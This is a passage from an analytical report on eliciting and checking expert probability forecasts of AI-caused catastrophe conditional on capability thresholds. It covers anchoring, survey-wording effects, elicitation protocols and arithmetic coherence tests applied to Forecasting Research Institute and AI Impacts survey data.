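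In a threshold forecast, the conditional question usually describes what AI can do, while the baseline question may not mention AI at all. Unpacking then widens the gap between the two answers, and anchoring narrows it. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which effect was stronger, so a survey could either overstate or understate the importance of a threshold.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

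The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect during its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked them for percentages, and their medians fell between those of the specialists and the superforecasters.

| Group | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
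|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Public, answering in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, answering "1 in X" after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For the last row, the institute resurveyed members of the same public sample. It showed them events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000. A difference between samples is unlikely to explain the drop, because the respondents came from the same pool. But the institute added the examples and changed the answer format at the same time, so it can't say how much each contributed.

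Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they were trying to say that, their earlier 2% may have meant the same thing, since 2% is low on a scale from 0 to 100.

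The institute had not tried the experiment on specialists or superforecasters when Karger spoke in September 2024. Their answers would probably change less than the public's, because many specialists already have considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. But even a much smaller change could alter the conclusion. If odds and examples lowered the specialists' answers by a factor of 100, their 3% would become 0.03%.

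Anchoring would matter less if a developer needed only the relative risk, because an expert who inflates the baseline and the conditional forecast by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. But a developer with a limit on annual risk needs the actual level. The ratio can also be misleading, since an expert who picks the lowest available number for both questions will seem to think that the threshold makes no difference.

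### Wording in the AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, often giving different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the combined forecast of 774 people did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

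This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better ought to be able to do every job. But the second group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. The questions also differed in that only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

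Some respondents may also have misread the occupation question as asking when employers would *adopt* the machines, although it said to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar mistake when it describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment.

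Grace and colleagues found another gap that affects P(C), this one between two ways of asking about timing. They gave half the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the milestone was by each. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked for the years. For machines that could do every task, respondents put the 50% point 34 years away when given fixed years and 17 years away when given fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two. A threshold survey that asks for the chance of crossing "by the end of 2028" uses the fixed-year format, so it will probably get a lower P(C) than one that asks for dates.

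The answers to the extinction questions are also inconsistent. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another gave a median probability of 10% that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second scenario can't be more likely than the first. Unpacking would explain the result, since the second question specifies a mechanism. The doubling probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Across the survey's questions about outcomes this bad, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance varied from 37.8% to 51.4%.

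These comparisons show that the wording changed the group's answers. They don't show that any individual researcher was incoherent, because different people answered the different versions. To find out whether one person's answers conflict, a survey has to ask that person both questions, but they may then notice the connection and adjust the second answer to fit.

Answers to an older question in the same series may show partition dependence, but we can't tell. In 2016 and again in 2019, AI researchers were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better than humans, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the full wording. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 2016 medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from best outcome to worst. Three of the five are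 close to 20%, the equal share. Researchers may have been that uncertain, or they may have started from an even split and not moved far from it. A second version of the question with the two good outcomes merged would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### What the countermeasures can do

The simplest way to reduce anchoring is to ask experts for the lowest and highest values they could defend before asking for their best guess. An expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and give too narrow a range. To name a highest value first, she has to imagine a world in which AI help with virology does matter. This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that order alone makes much difference, and the first extreme can itself become an anchor.

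The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which is widely used in environmental risk assessment, adds a further step. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then her confidence that the truth lies within the range. She can therefore choose a range that seems natural, rather than having to find one she is, say, 90% sure contains the truth, as in older methods. An analyst can then widen or narrow every expert's range to the same level of confidence.

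Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in 2010 on 79 experts in health and ecology. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time, which still shows overconfidence, but less than earlier studies had typically found. The experts were estimating things like disease rates, which someone could later count. Nobody will ever observe the "true" probability of an epidemic in 2028, so a range of 0.5% to 4% for that probability can't be checked in the same way. The test also measured overconfidence rather than anchoring, so it gives no reason to think that the four steps stop experts from anchoring a conditional forecast on the baseline.

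Murray and colleagues put the four-step question to human experts, but they also have a language model make estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts. The model's estimates agreed to within 3.6 percentage points when the same AI systems were described through two similar benchmarks. But the estimates would also agree if the model anchored in the same way each time. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares direct questions with questions that ask for several estimates, and its title is a warning against assuming that a better format will fix a model's biases.

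Experts can get some practice with small probabilities by estimating risks that are already known. One example Karger gave in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris is the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, where forecasters can check their answers. Training in probability improved accuracy in a two-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, but most of the questions weren't about events with a chance of one in thousands. Karger said that early data from a few hundred people in a new experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events. He wasn't yet sure the result would hold up.

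Practice answers are also anchors. The public survey showed how strongly a list of rare events can lower people's forecasts. If every event on the list is rarer than 1 in 100,000, forecasters may infer that the catastrophe should be too. It seems safer to use events with probabilities ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and to remove the list before asking the real questions.

Asking experts for private estimates first keeps them from anchoring on each other's numbers. In the IDEA protocol, experts make their estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them. The institute's tournament also began with private forecasts. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI specialists' fell from 6% to 3%. Without the private forecasts, nobody would know that the gap between the groups had once been twice as wide.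 Karger cautioned that the change might reflect news during those months as well as persuasion, and the tournament had no comparison group that skipped the discussion. Private estimates also don't prevent an expert from anchoring on a baseline she has written down herself.

Nuclear and seismic studies often begin with a briefing in which a specialist explains anchoring and overconfidence to the panel. This is probably worth an hour, since it gives the experts a shared vocabulary for questioning each other's estimates. But if every panel member attends, the study can't show what they would have said without the briefing. Fox and Clemen found that top decision analysts were susceptible to biases in judgement even though they can be expected to know a good deal about them, so a briefing isn't a reason to trust the numbers.

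### An order for the questions

No experiment has compared complete question orders for threshold forecasts of catastrophe, so any recommendation relies partly on judgement. The most useful step is probably to ask for the baseline and conditional forecasts at different times, and to hide the first answer when asking for the second. The table shows one way to do this.

| Stage | What each expert does | Main cost |
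|---|---|---|
| Practice | Estimates about ten events with known probabilities, checks the answers, and puts them away | Half an hour, and some risk that the answers act as anchors |
| First session | Gives the baseline P(U) before the survey mentions the threshold, then P(C) | The expert may not think of AI when giving the baseline |
| Second session, a week later | Gives P(U\|C) and P(U\|not C), without seeing the earlier answers | Some experts drop out, and news may change their views |
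| Range | Gives low and high values for P(U\|C), then a best guess and a confidence level | Three more numbers for each conditional forecast |
| Discussion | Sees the panel's anonymous answers, discusses the reasons, and answers everything again in private | Several hours, and the first answers still act as anchors |

If the panel is large enough, half of it should take the two sessions in reverse order, so that the difference between the halves measures how much the order matters. With a panel of 46, like the experts in the biosecurity survey, each half would have only 23 people, and only a large difference would stand out from ordinary disagreement. A smaller panel should probably keep to one order and put the baseline first, because a baseline given after a vivid description of dangerous AI is no longer free of the assumption that the threshold has been reached.

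Each expert could enter a probability as a percentage or a frequency and see both, for example "0.1%, or 1 in 1,000". This makes it harder to write 1% when meaning only "very unlikely", although it doesn't show which number is right. The survey should let experts type any value, since some will choose the lowest option on a slider or list just because it is the lowest.

Using the four-step format for every question is harder to justify. With two bands, the survey needs a baseline, a probability for each band, and a forecast of the harm for each band and for neither. That makes six questions, or 24 numbers with four steps each. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Using the four steps only for the two forecasts that assume a threshold is crossed would cut the total to 12 and leave experts more time to explain why crossing it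 changes their forecasts.

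## Testing a set of answers for coherence

A survey that asks for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) leaves P(U|not C) open. Because the missing number can be anything from 0 to 1, the law of total probability limits the other three but doesn't fix them. An analyst can check these limits with simple arithmetic. The checks become stricter as a survey asks more questions.

### The floor and the ceiling

Suppose the harm never happens unless AI crosses the threshold. P(U|not C) is then zero, and the baseline is as low as the other two answers allow:

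P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U|C)

The hypothetical expert in the first section, with a baseline of 0.3%, was below a floor of 0.6%.

Dividing both sides by P(U|C) shows that P(C) can't exceed 1 divided by the relative risk. An expert who thinks that crossing a threshold would multiply the risk by five can give the crossing at most a 20% chance. The largest relative risk that McCaslin and colleagues report from superforecasters is 23.2, for a condition in which AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. Anyone who accepts that figure can give the condition at most a 4.3% chance.

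If the baseline equals the floor, the answers are coherent, but they imply that the harm is impossible unless the threshold is crossed, which few experts mean. McCaslin and colleagues' survey software asked people to revise these answers as well as incoherent ones.

The ceiling comes from the opposite supposition, that the harm is certain if AI doesn't cross the threshold:

P(U) ≤ P(C) × P(U|C) + 1 − P(C)

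This limit matters for people whom the condition would reassure. Ume gave a baseline risk of catastrophe of 60%, and a risk of 3% if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself. These answers are coherent only if Ume gave that finding at most a 41% chance, and Ume gave it 6%. If Ume had given it 50%, the baseline could have been no higher than 51.5%, even if catastrophe were certain without the finding. The limit hardly matters for someone with a 1% baseline, because only a P(C) above 99% could break it.

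### When the survey asks for all four numbers

If the expert also gives P(U|not C), the four answers must satisfy the law of total probability exactly. A quick first check is whether the baseline lies between the two conditional forecasts. Suppose an expert gives a baseline of 1%, a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, a 3% risk if it is crossed and a 1.5% risk if it is not. The first three answers are coherent because the baseline is above the floor of 0.6% (20% of 3%). But both conditional forecasts are above the baseline, which is impossible whatever the value of P(C).

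The answers need not satisfy the law exactly, because people round. Forecaster B in the first section gave a baseline of 1% when the other answers required 1.1%, and may have rounded to the nearest whole number. A fair analyst would check whether the answers could be rounded versions of coherent ones. Allowing an error of one percentage point either way is too generous for rare harms, since someone could then answer 0.1% when the law requires 1.1%, which is eleven times as much.

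*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures how incoherent a forecaster's probabilities are by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the score is about 0.01, the paper's cut-off for failing. If the two numbers are 89% and 1%, the total is also off by ten points, but the score is about 0.057 because an error of a given size matters more near 0 or 1. The measure therefore suits catastrophe forecasts better than a fixed number of points would.

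### Nested thresholds

Many surveys ask about several thresholds of increasing difficulty. A model can't pass a replication test in at least 16 of 20 attempts without also passing it in at least 10, so the harder result can't be more probable. In general, if C₂ can happen only when C₁ does, then

P(C₂) ≤ P(C₁)

The same rule covers deadlines. The chance that AI crosses a threshold by 2028 can't be higher than the chance that it does so by 2030.

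Two conditions in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues are nearly nested. One required AI to cause more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days by 2030. The other required two disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. That second disaster would almost always meet the single-disaster condition too, so the two-disaster condition should get the lower probability. The medians followed this order, at 17% and 9% for the concerned group and 3% and 0.2% for the skeptics, though individual forecasters could still have reversed it.

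The law doesn't require the risk to rise with each stricter condition. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 32% given the single disaster and 37% given the pair. When participants considered the pair again at greater length, their median was 17%. Either a rise or a fall can be reasonable, because a second disaster suggests that AI is more dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

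A stricter condition picks out some of the futures in which the easier one holds, and those may be safer than the rest. Suppose AI crosses an easier threshold in 300 of 1,000 futures, and 6 of the 300 contain a catastrophe, a risk of 2%. It crosses a harder threshold in 100 of them. If only one of the 100 contains a catastrophe, the risk given the harder threshold is 1%, and it is 2.5% in the 200 futures where AI crosses only the easier one. The law does set an upper limit, because the 100 futures can't contain more than the 6 catastrophes available:

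P(C₂) × P(U|C₂) ≤ P(C₁) × P(U|C₁)

### Several thresholds and one joint distribution

An expert can pass all these checks and still contradict herself. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that AI will match expert virologists (V) and a 10% chance that it will be able to replicate itself (R). She puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if V happens and 8% if R happens. She gives a 5% chance that both will happen and puts the risk at 10% if they do. Her baseline risk is 1%.

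In 1,000 futures, 8 catastrophes occur where AI crosses threshold V and 8 where it crosses threshold R. Both counts include the same 5 catastrophes, which occur where AI crosses both thresholds, so 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 catastrophes occur where it crosses at least one. But her baseline implies only 10 catastrophes across all 1,000 futures.

An analyst can find such contradictions systematically by listing every kind of future and treating the number of futures of each kind as an unknown. With two thresholds and one harm, there are eight kinds, because each threshold is either crossed or not and the harm either occurs or does not.

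| Thresholds AI crosses | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both | a | b |
| V only | c | d |
| R only | e | f |
| Neither | g | h |

The eight unknowns must be non-negative and add up to 1,000, and each of her answers gives an equation. Her 5% chance of both gives a + b = 50, and the 10% risk then gives a = 5. The 8% risk given V makes a + c equal to 8% of 100, so c is 3. The same reasoning makes e equal to 3. The baseline gives a + c + e + g = 10, so g would have to be −1. No collection of futures fits her answers, so they don't belong to any joint distribution (a single assignment of probabilities to every combination of events).

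When there are more unknowns than equations, an analyst needs a linear program. This standard computer method finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, or the largest or smallest value that one of those numbers can take. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) traces its use on probabilities to a 1965 paper by Hailperin. Conditional forecasts can be included too, because "8% given V" can be rewritten as the linear equation a + c = 0.08 × (a + b + c + d).

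The program can also show which forecasts would be coherent with the analyst's other answers. If she removes her 10% forecast for the case where AI crosses both thresholds and keeps everything else, solutions exist, and the value of *a* can be anything from 6 to 8. Her other answers therefore imply a risk of 12% to 16% in that case.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) presents this check alongside de Finetti's betting test, and answers that fail one also fail the other.

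Free software can test whether a set of forecasts is coherent. *Probability bounds of logical expressions* describes a function for the programming language R that takes forecasts, including conditional ones, and returns the lowest and highest values they allow for any other probability. The function returns "NA" if the forecasts contradict each other, according to its manual, *Probability Inference for Propositional Logic*.

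The test can miss contradictions between forecasts that depend on a condition the expert considers impossible. Suppose she gives V probability zero, but says that if V happened, catastrophe and no catastrophe would each have a 70% chance. Both equations reduce to 0 = 0, so the program doesn't detect that the two chances add up to more than 100%. *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) gives a procedure for catching such errors. The analyst solves the whole system, picks out the forecasts whose conditions have probability zero in every solution, and tests them separately, repeating this as often as necessary.

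The number of events is a harder problem, because each new event doubles the number of kinds of future. The 37 conditions in the 2023 study, together with the catastrophe itself, would produce about 275 billion. Kaski and colleagues explain that deciding whether any joint distribution fits the forecasts is NP-hard, even if the forecasts concern only single events and pairs. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

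For that study the joint check would have added little anyway, because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how the conditions were related. If logically unrelated conditions each pass the floor and ceiling tests against the same baseline, some joint distribution always fits them. To build one, an analyst can separate the futures with a catastrophe from those without. The floor test guarantees that there are enough catastrophes for each condition, and the ceiling test guarantees enough of the other futures. The analyst can then distribute each condition within the two groups independently of the others. (Participants' baselines also changed during the study, so an analyst would have to choose one.)

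The check is therefore worth running only if the survey asks about combinations or includes conditions that are logically connected. McCaslin and colleagues collected forecasts from superforecasters for all 16 combinations of outcomes on four conditions. If someone gives a risk and a probability for each combination, and the probabilities add up to 100%, they have specified a joint distribution directly. The analyst then only has to compare the baseline implied by that distribution with the one the person stated.

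Forecasters in other fields have long faced the same problem in cross-impact analysis, a method for estimating how events change each other's chances. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) sets out which combinations of baseline and conditional probabilities are consistent with the laws of probability. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* applies the method to nuclear waste repositories. It turns experts' statements into constraints on a joint distribution and calculates the lowest and highest overall risk they allow. A safety assessor can then use the highest figure without asking the experts about every combination of events.

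### How often random answers pass

Rosenberg and colleagues remark that even random answers would sometimes be coherent. To interpret a pass, an analyst needs to know how often this would happen. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, offer a simple method. They assume that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so its chance of being coherent is the width of the range that the person's other answers allow. They then subtract this chance from the share of people who were coherent.

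Suppose all three answers are random and independent. P(C) and P(U|C) each average one half, so their product, the floor, averages one quarter. A random baseline therefore passes the floor test 75% of the time. The distance from floor to ceiling is 1 − P(C), which averages one half, so the baseline passes both tests 50% of the time.

Real experts' baselines aren't random, so it is more informative to fix the baseline at some value u and let the other two answers vary. If P(C) is at most u, the floor test can't fail, and this happens with probability u. If P(C) has some larger value x, the expert passes only when P(U|C) is at most u/x. Averaging u/x over values of x from u to 1 adds u × ln(1/u), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the total is

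Chance of passing the floor test = u + u × ln(1/u)

| Baseline P(U) | Passes the floor test | Passes floor and ceiling | Passes both if P(C) is fixed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 1% | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| 20% | 52% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 85% | 69% | 100% |

Random answers pass the test only about one time in 18 when the baseline is 1%, but about half the time when it is 20%. By this measure, a pass is much stronger evidence of coherence for a skeptic at 1% than for a worried expert at 20%.

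The comparison favors skeptics, however, because it assumes that someone with a 1% baseline is as likely to give a conditional forecast of 90% as one of 2%. If people instead choose P(C) at random and get their conditional forecast by multiplying their baseline by a random factor between 1 and 5, they pass the floor test about 40% of the time, whether the baseline is 1% or 20%. Someone who gives C a 5% chance can multiply her baseline by up to 20 and still pass. In the 2023 study, the skeptics' median P(C) was 5% or lower for 22 of the 37 conditions, so many of their answers could include increases that large and still pass.

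Cruz and colleagues warn that people's estimates may also favour the ends of the scale, which would change the chance of passing a coherence test. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* found that in two of four kinds of inference, people were clearly more likely to be coherent when the allowed range was wide, so some of their success was probably luck.

Random answers are less likely to pass the stricter tests. Two random probabilities for nested thresholds are in the right order half the time, three are in order one time in six, and four one time in 24. If a survey asks for all four numbers and allows an error of one point either way, random answers pass about 2% of the time. In the example with V and R, only a forecast between 12% and 16% would have fitted the other answers, so a random forecast had a 4% chance of passing.

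### Passing by repeating the baseline

A forecaster can always pass the floor and ceiling tests, without thinking about the threshold at all, by repeating the baseline as the conditional forecast. The example entry in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code from the 2023 study, shows this pattern. Eve, one of the skeptics, gave a 3% baseline. She gave a 15% chance that AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and that some breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Her forecast of catastrophe if this happened was also 3%.

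The floor is 15% of 3%, or 0.45%, and the implied complement is 3%. Anyone who repeats the baseline gets a floor no higher than the baseline and a complement equal to it, because the floor is a fraction of the baseline and the baseline is a weighted average of the repeated forecast and the complement. Eve may well have thought carefully and concluded that cyberattacks didn't affect the risk, but an expert who anchored completely on her first answer would have written the same three numbers.

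Partial anchoring also helps people pass. The expert in the previous section would have put the risk of an epidemic at 5% in the virology scenario if asked about it alone, but she said 1.5% with her baseline of 0.3% in view. Suppose she gives the scenario a 15% chance. An answer of 5% would require a baseline of at least 0.75%, so she would fail, but 1.5% requires only 0.225%, so she passes. Anchoring has hidden a conflict between her real opinions about the threshold and the baseline.

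A good score can therefore come from a survey's layout. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) found in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* that people were coherent more often than chance would predict, and did much better when related statements appeared together than when they were in separate tasks. Cruz and colleagues found no such general benefit, since people in their experiments were mostly coherent above chance in both layouts. The exception was the conjunction fallacy, in which people give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, and showing the statements together didn't correct it. Failing the floor test amounts to the same mistake, because it means giving U a lower probability than P(C) × P(U|C), which is the probability of "C and U".

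The evidence on question layout is mixed, but passing a coherence test should count for more if the expert answered in separate sessions without seeing her earlier answers, and for less if software prompted her to fix incoherent answers. Prompts help catch slips, but the survey should save the original answers, because only those show whether she was coherent without help.

### The limit on expected change

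The floor test also applies to an expert's own future opinions. Suppose she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, but thinks there is a 20% chance that her forecast will be 1% or higher in a few years. If she trusts her future self to respond sensibly to evidence, she should expect catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where her forecast rises that high. Her present forecast should therefore be at least 20% × 1%, or 0.2%, which is twice the one she gave.

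In general, let C be the event that her later forecast is at least t. P(U|C) is then at least t, and the floor test becomes

P(later forecast is at least t) ≤ P(U) / t

Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance that it will later reach 1%. The chance can be 10% only if her forecast would fall to zero in all other futures. If she gives a 5% chance of reaching exactly 1%, her forecast must average about 0.05% in the rest. A coherent skeptic expects to become slightly less worried in most futures and much more worried in a few. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same rule to AI risk in 2023, writing that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double. He asked people who dismiss the risk whether they were so confident that they would never end up worried.

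One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues discovered the rule unprompted. This skeptic, whose first forecast was one in 100 million, guessed there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. If a forecast can rise but not fall, its expected future value is higher than its present value. The participant realized that the forecast might be too low and raised it tenfold.

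The limit applies only to opinions the forecaster would share. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the median superforecaster, who had put the risk at 0.38%, would put it at 5% or more in 2030. A superforecaster who also puts the risk at 0.38%, and would adopt the new median as her own view, can coherently give this at most a 7.6% chance. The concerned group's median answer was 30%. This is coherent because they already thought the risk was much higher and could expect superforecasters to move toward their view.

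A large rise in a forecast also doesn't prove afterwards that the forecaster was incoherent, since someone who gave the rise a 10% chance should sometimes see it happen. Even if a hundred skeptics all move from 0.1% to 1%, they may have reacted to the same surprising news. The check works best in advance, and requires asking only one extra question: how likely is it that your forecast will be 1% or higher by the end of 2028? An expert at 0.1% who answers 30% needs to revise one of those two numbers, even if no threshold has been crossed yet.

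## How forecasts of AI risk have done on the tests

Rosenberg and colleagues applied the floor test to their 2023 study, in which 22 participants produced 647 sets of answers, each with a baseline, P(C) and P(U|C). They asked participants to revise any set whose baseline was below the floor. In six sets, the participant declined or gave answers that were still incoherent. In seven others, the implied complement was exactly 0% or 100%, which is coherent, but the researchers believed it was a mistake. They dropped all 13 sets, or 2% of the total, and thought this rate was consistent with participants who understood the task and made a few honest mistakes.

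The true error rate was probably higher than 2%, because that figure counts only errors that remained after a request to fix them. Rosenberg and colleagues don't say how many sets failed at first. They also never asked for P(U|not C), so nobody could contradict themselves about it.

Four of the 13 dropped sets came from one question, which asked whether superforecasters would change their minds on AI risk. At most 22 people answered it, so at least 18% of its sets failed, compared with about 1.4% for the other questions. The floor test is unusually hard to pass on this question. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% but would raise that to 5% if fellow superforecasters did. To pass, the skeptic can give at most a 2% chance to the other superforecasters making that change.

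### How much room the forecasters had

Dividing the floor by the baseline shows how close someone came to failing. The ratio, P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U), is the share of the person's probability of catastrophe that comes from futures where the condition holds. It can't exceed 100% if the forecasts are coherent. The next table gives this share for five participants, whose conditions were the self-replication finding and the burst of economic growth described earlier.

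| Forecaster and condition | Baseline P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | Share of catastrophes with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, self-replication | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5% | 25% |
| Gus, self-replication | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5% | 35% |
| Ash, growth | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Yael, self-replication | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 42% |
| Vincent, growth | 30% | 35% | 60% | 70% |

All five pass easily. The three skeptics, Kim, Gus and Ash, would still have passed if they had judged their conditions about four, three and ten times as likely, respectively. Some skeptics were almost certain to pass. One gave the self-replication finding a one-in-a-million chance, so with a baseline of 0.1%, that person would have passed even after predicting that catastrophe was certain if the finding occurred.

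Kim's answer contains a mistake that the test can't detect. Kim wrote that the finding would raise the risk of disaster about 100-fold, but going from 0.02% to 5% is a 250-fold rise. A 100-fold rise would give a conditional forecast of 2%. Both forecasts are coherent, but a developer using the forecast would want to know which one Kim meant.

The study's public data aren't enough to determine how coherent the participants were, because the Forecasting Research Institute recorded only the baseline, P(C) and P(U|C) for each set. Rerunning the test also requires choosing among a participant's changing baselines, and the result can depend on that choice. For example, someone who gave a condition a 60% chance and made a conditional forecast of 40% would need a baseline of at least 24%. They would pass at 25% and fail at 20%, which were the concerned group's median baselines at the start and end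 of the project.

### Practised forecasters and misleading averages

The later study by McCaslin and colleagues provides better evidence about first attempts. They surveyed eight superforecasters and eleven concerned experts about events that might signal a risk of human extinction from AI. They report that their forecasters "often initially struggled" to give coherent conditional forecasts, and that the usual error was the one the floor test detects. All eight superforecasters had recently taken part in the 2023 study, in which the median skeptic spent 80 hours. If people with that much practice still made the error often, it was probably common in the earlier study too, before forecasters were asked to revise.

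The survey software prompted people once per question to correct incoherent forecasts, and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent at the end. The final data therefore can't show how often the superforecasters gave incoherent forecasts without help. The project's interviews, a separate stage in which 24 people proposed warning signs, had no such software. One interviewee gave incoherent probabilities for three events, and the researchers left those probabilities out of their averages.

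The survey's published averages look much less coherent than the individual answers probably were. Multiplying P(C) by the relative risk gives the same share of catastrophes as before. For three of the superforecasters' fifteen questions, the product of the two averages is above 100%.

| Condition | Average P(C) | Average relative risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems lock many people out of their assets, elections or other basic services | 16% | 13.4 | 214% |
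| By 2050, AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and the response is ineffectual | 6% | 23.2 | 139% |
| By 2030, experts or developers conclude after a costly incident that a leading lab's AI behaved deceptively | 32% | 3.2 | 102% |

Rounding could explain the last row. The first row would be a clear error if it came from one person, since a relative risk of 13.4 allows a P(C) of at most 7.5%. But a single superforecaster produced nearly all of that 13.4. This person gave the lockout a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100. The other seven gave the lockout an 18% chance on average, and on average didn't change their forecasts. Averaging one factor of 100 with seven that average 1 gives 13.4.

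The outlier's forecast is coherent, with a lockout preceding half of the extinction scenarios, and the others' figures are unremarkable too. The impossible 214% appears because the average relative risk comes almost entirely from someone who thought a lockout very unlikely, while the average probability of a lockout, P(C), comes from people who thought it wouldn't affect the risk.

With a different average, the group narrowly passes the test, assuming the other seven kept their baselines exactly. The average conditional forecast would then be about 1.5%, six times the average baseline of 0.25%, which allows a P(C) of up to about 17%.

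One strong opinion also accounts for much of the 23.2. If the other six people who answered that question hadn't moved at all, the remaining person's factor would have been about 156, and that person could have given the deaths at most a 0.64% chance. Neither 13.4 nor 23.2 should be read as what a typical superforecaster believes. (The concerned experts' averages pass on all 13 of their questions, the closest at 86%.)

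Seven of the superforecasters took the more demanding survey seven or eight months after the main one. It asked about all 16 combinations of four conditions, and the researchers showed everyone the baseline their answers implied. Two people's baselines were much higher than in the main survey, rising from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The other five people's baselines hadn't changed.

McCaslin and colleagues say that the two increases may reflect events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios. If thinking through the scenarios caused them, the two people's old baselines were about a quarter of what their more detailed opinions implied. That would be a much larger inconsistency than the slips a prompt usually catches, and the floor test could not have detected it.

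The combined survey also gave less extreme relative risks. Even with all four alarming conditions met, including the million deaths, the group's risk forecast was only 10.7 times its baseline. The researchers averaged the forecasts before dividing, so one person's extreme ratio counted for less, and the higher baseline reduced the ratio further.

### The biosecurity survey and the meaning of "baseline"

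*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study behind the biosecurity forecasts that opened the first section. The survey covered 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In some of them, the experts' median forecast rose about as much as in the virology scenario, where it went from 0.3% to 1.5%.

That fivefold rise is coherent only if the virology scenario has at most a 20% chance. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts had to suppose that the evaluation took place in the first quarter of 2026. The relevant P(C) is therefore the chance of crossing the threshold by then, not of ever crossing it.

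The experts' timelines suggest that many of them were under the limit. The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. If an expert answering in early 2025 thought there was an even chance of this within six years, and that the chance was the same each year until it happened, she would give about 11% for the first year. The floor would then be 0.165%, which is below 0.3%, and the implied risk of an epidemic if the threshold was not crossed would be about 0.15%. An epidemic would be ten times as likely if the threshold was crossed as if it was not.

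If an expert had shorter timelines and gave AI an even chance of reaching the threshold within three years, the same calculation would give about 21% for the first year, just over the limit. To be coherent, she would need a higher baseline or a lower conditional forecast than the medians. Such experts are of some practical interest because AI matched the virologists years earlier than most participants expected.

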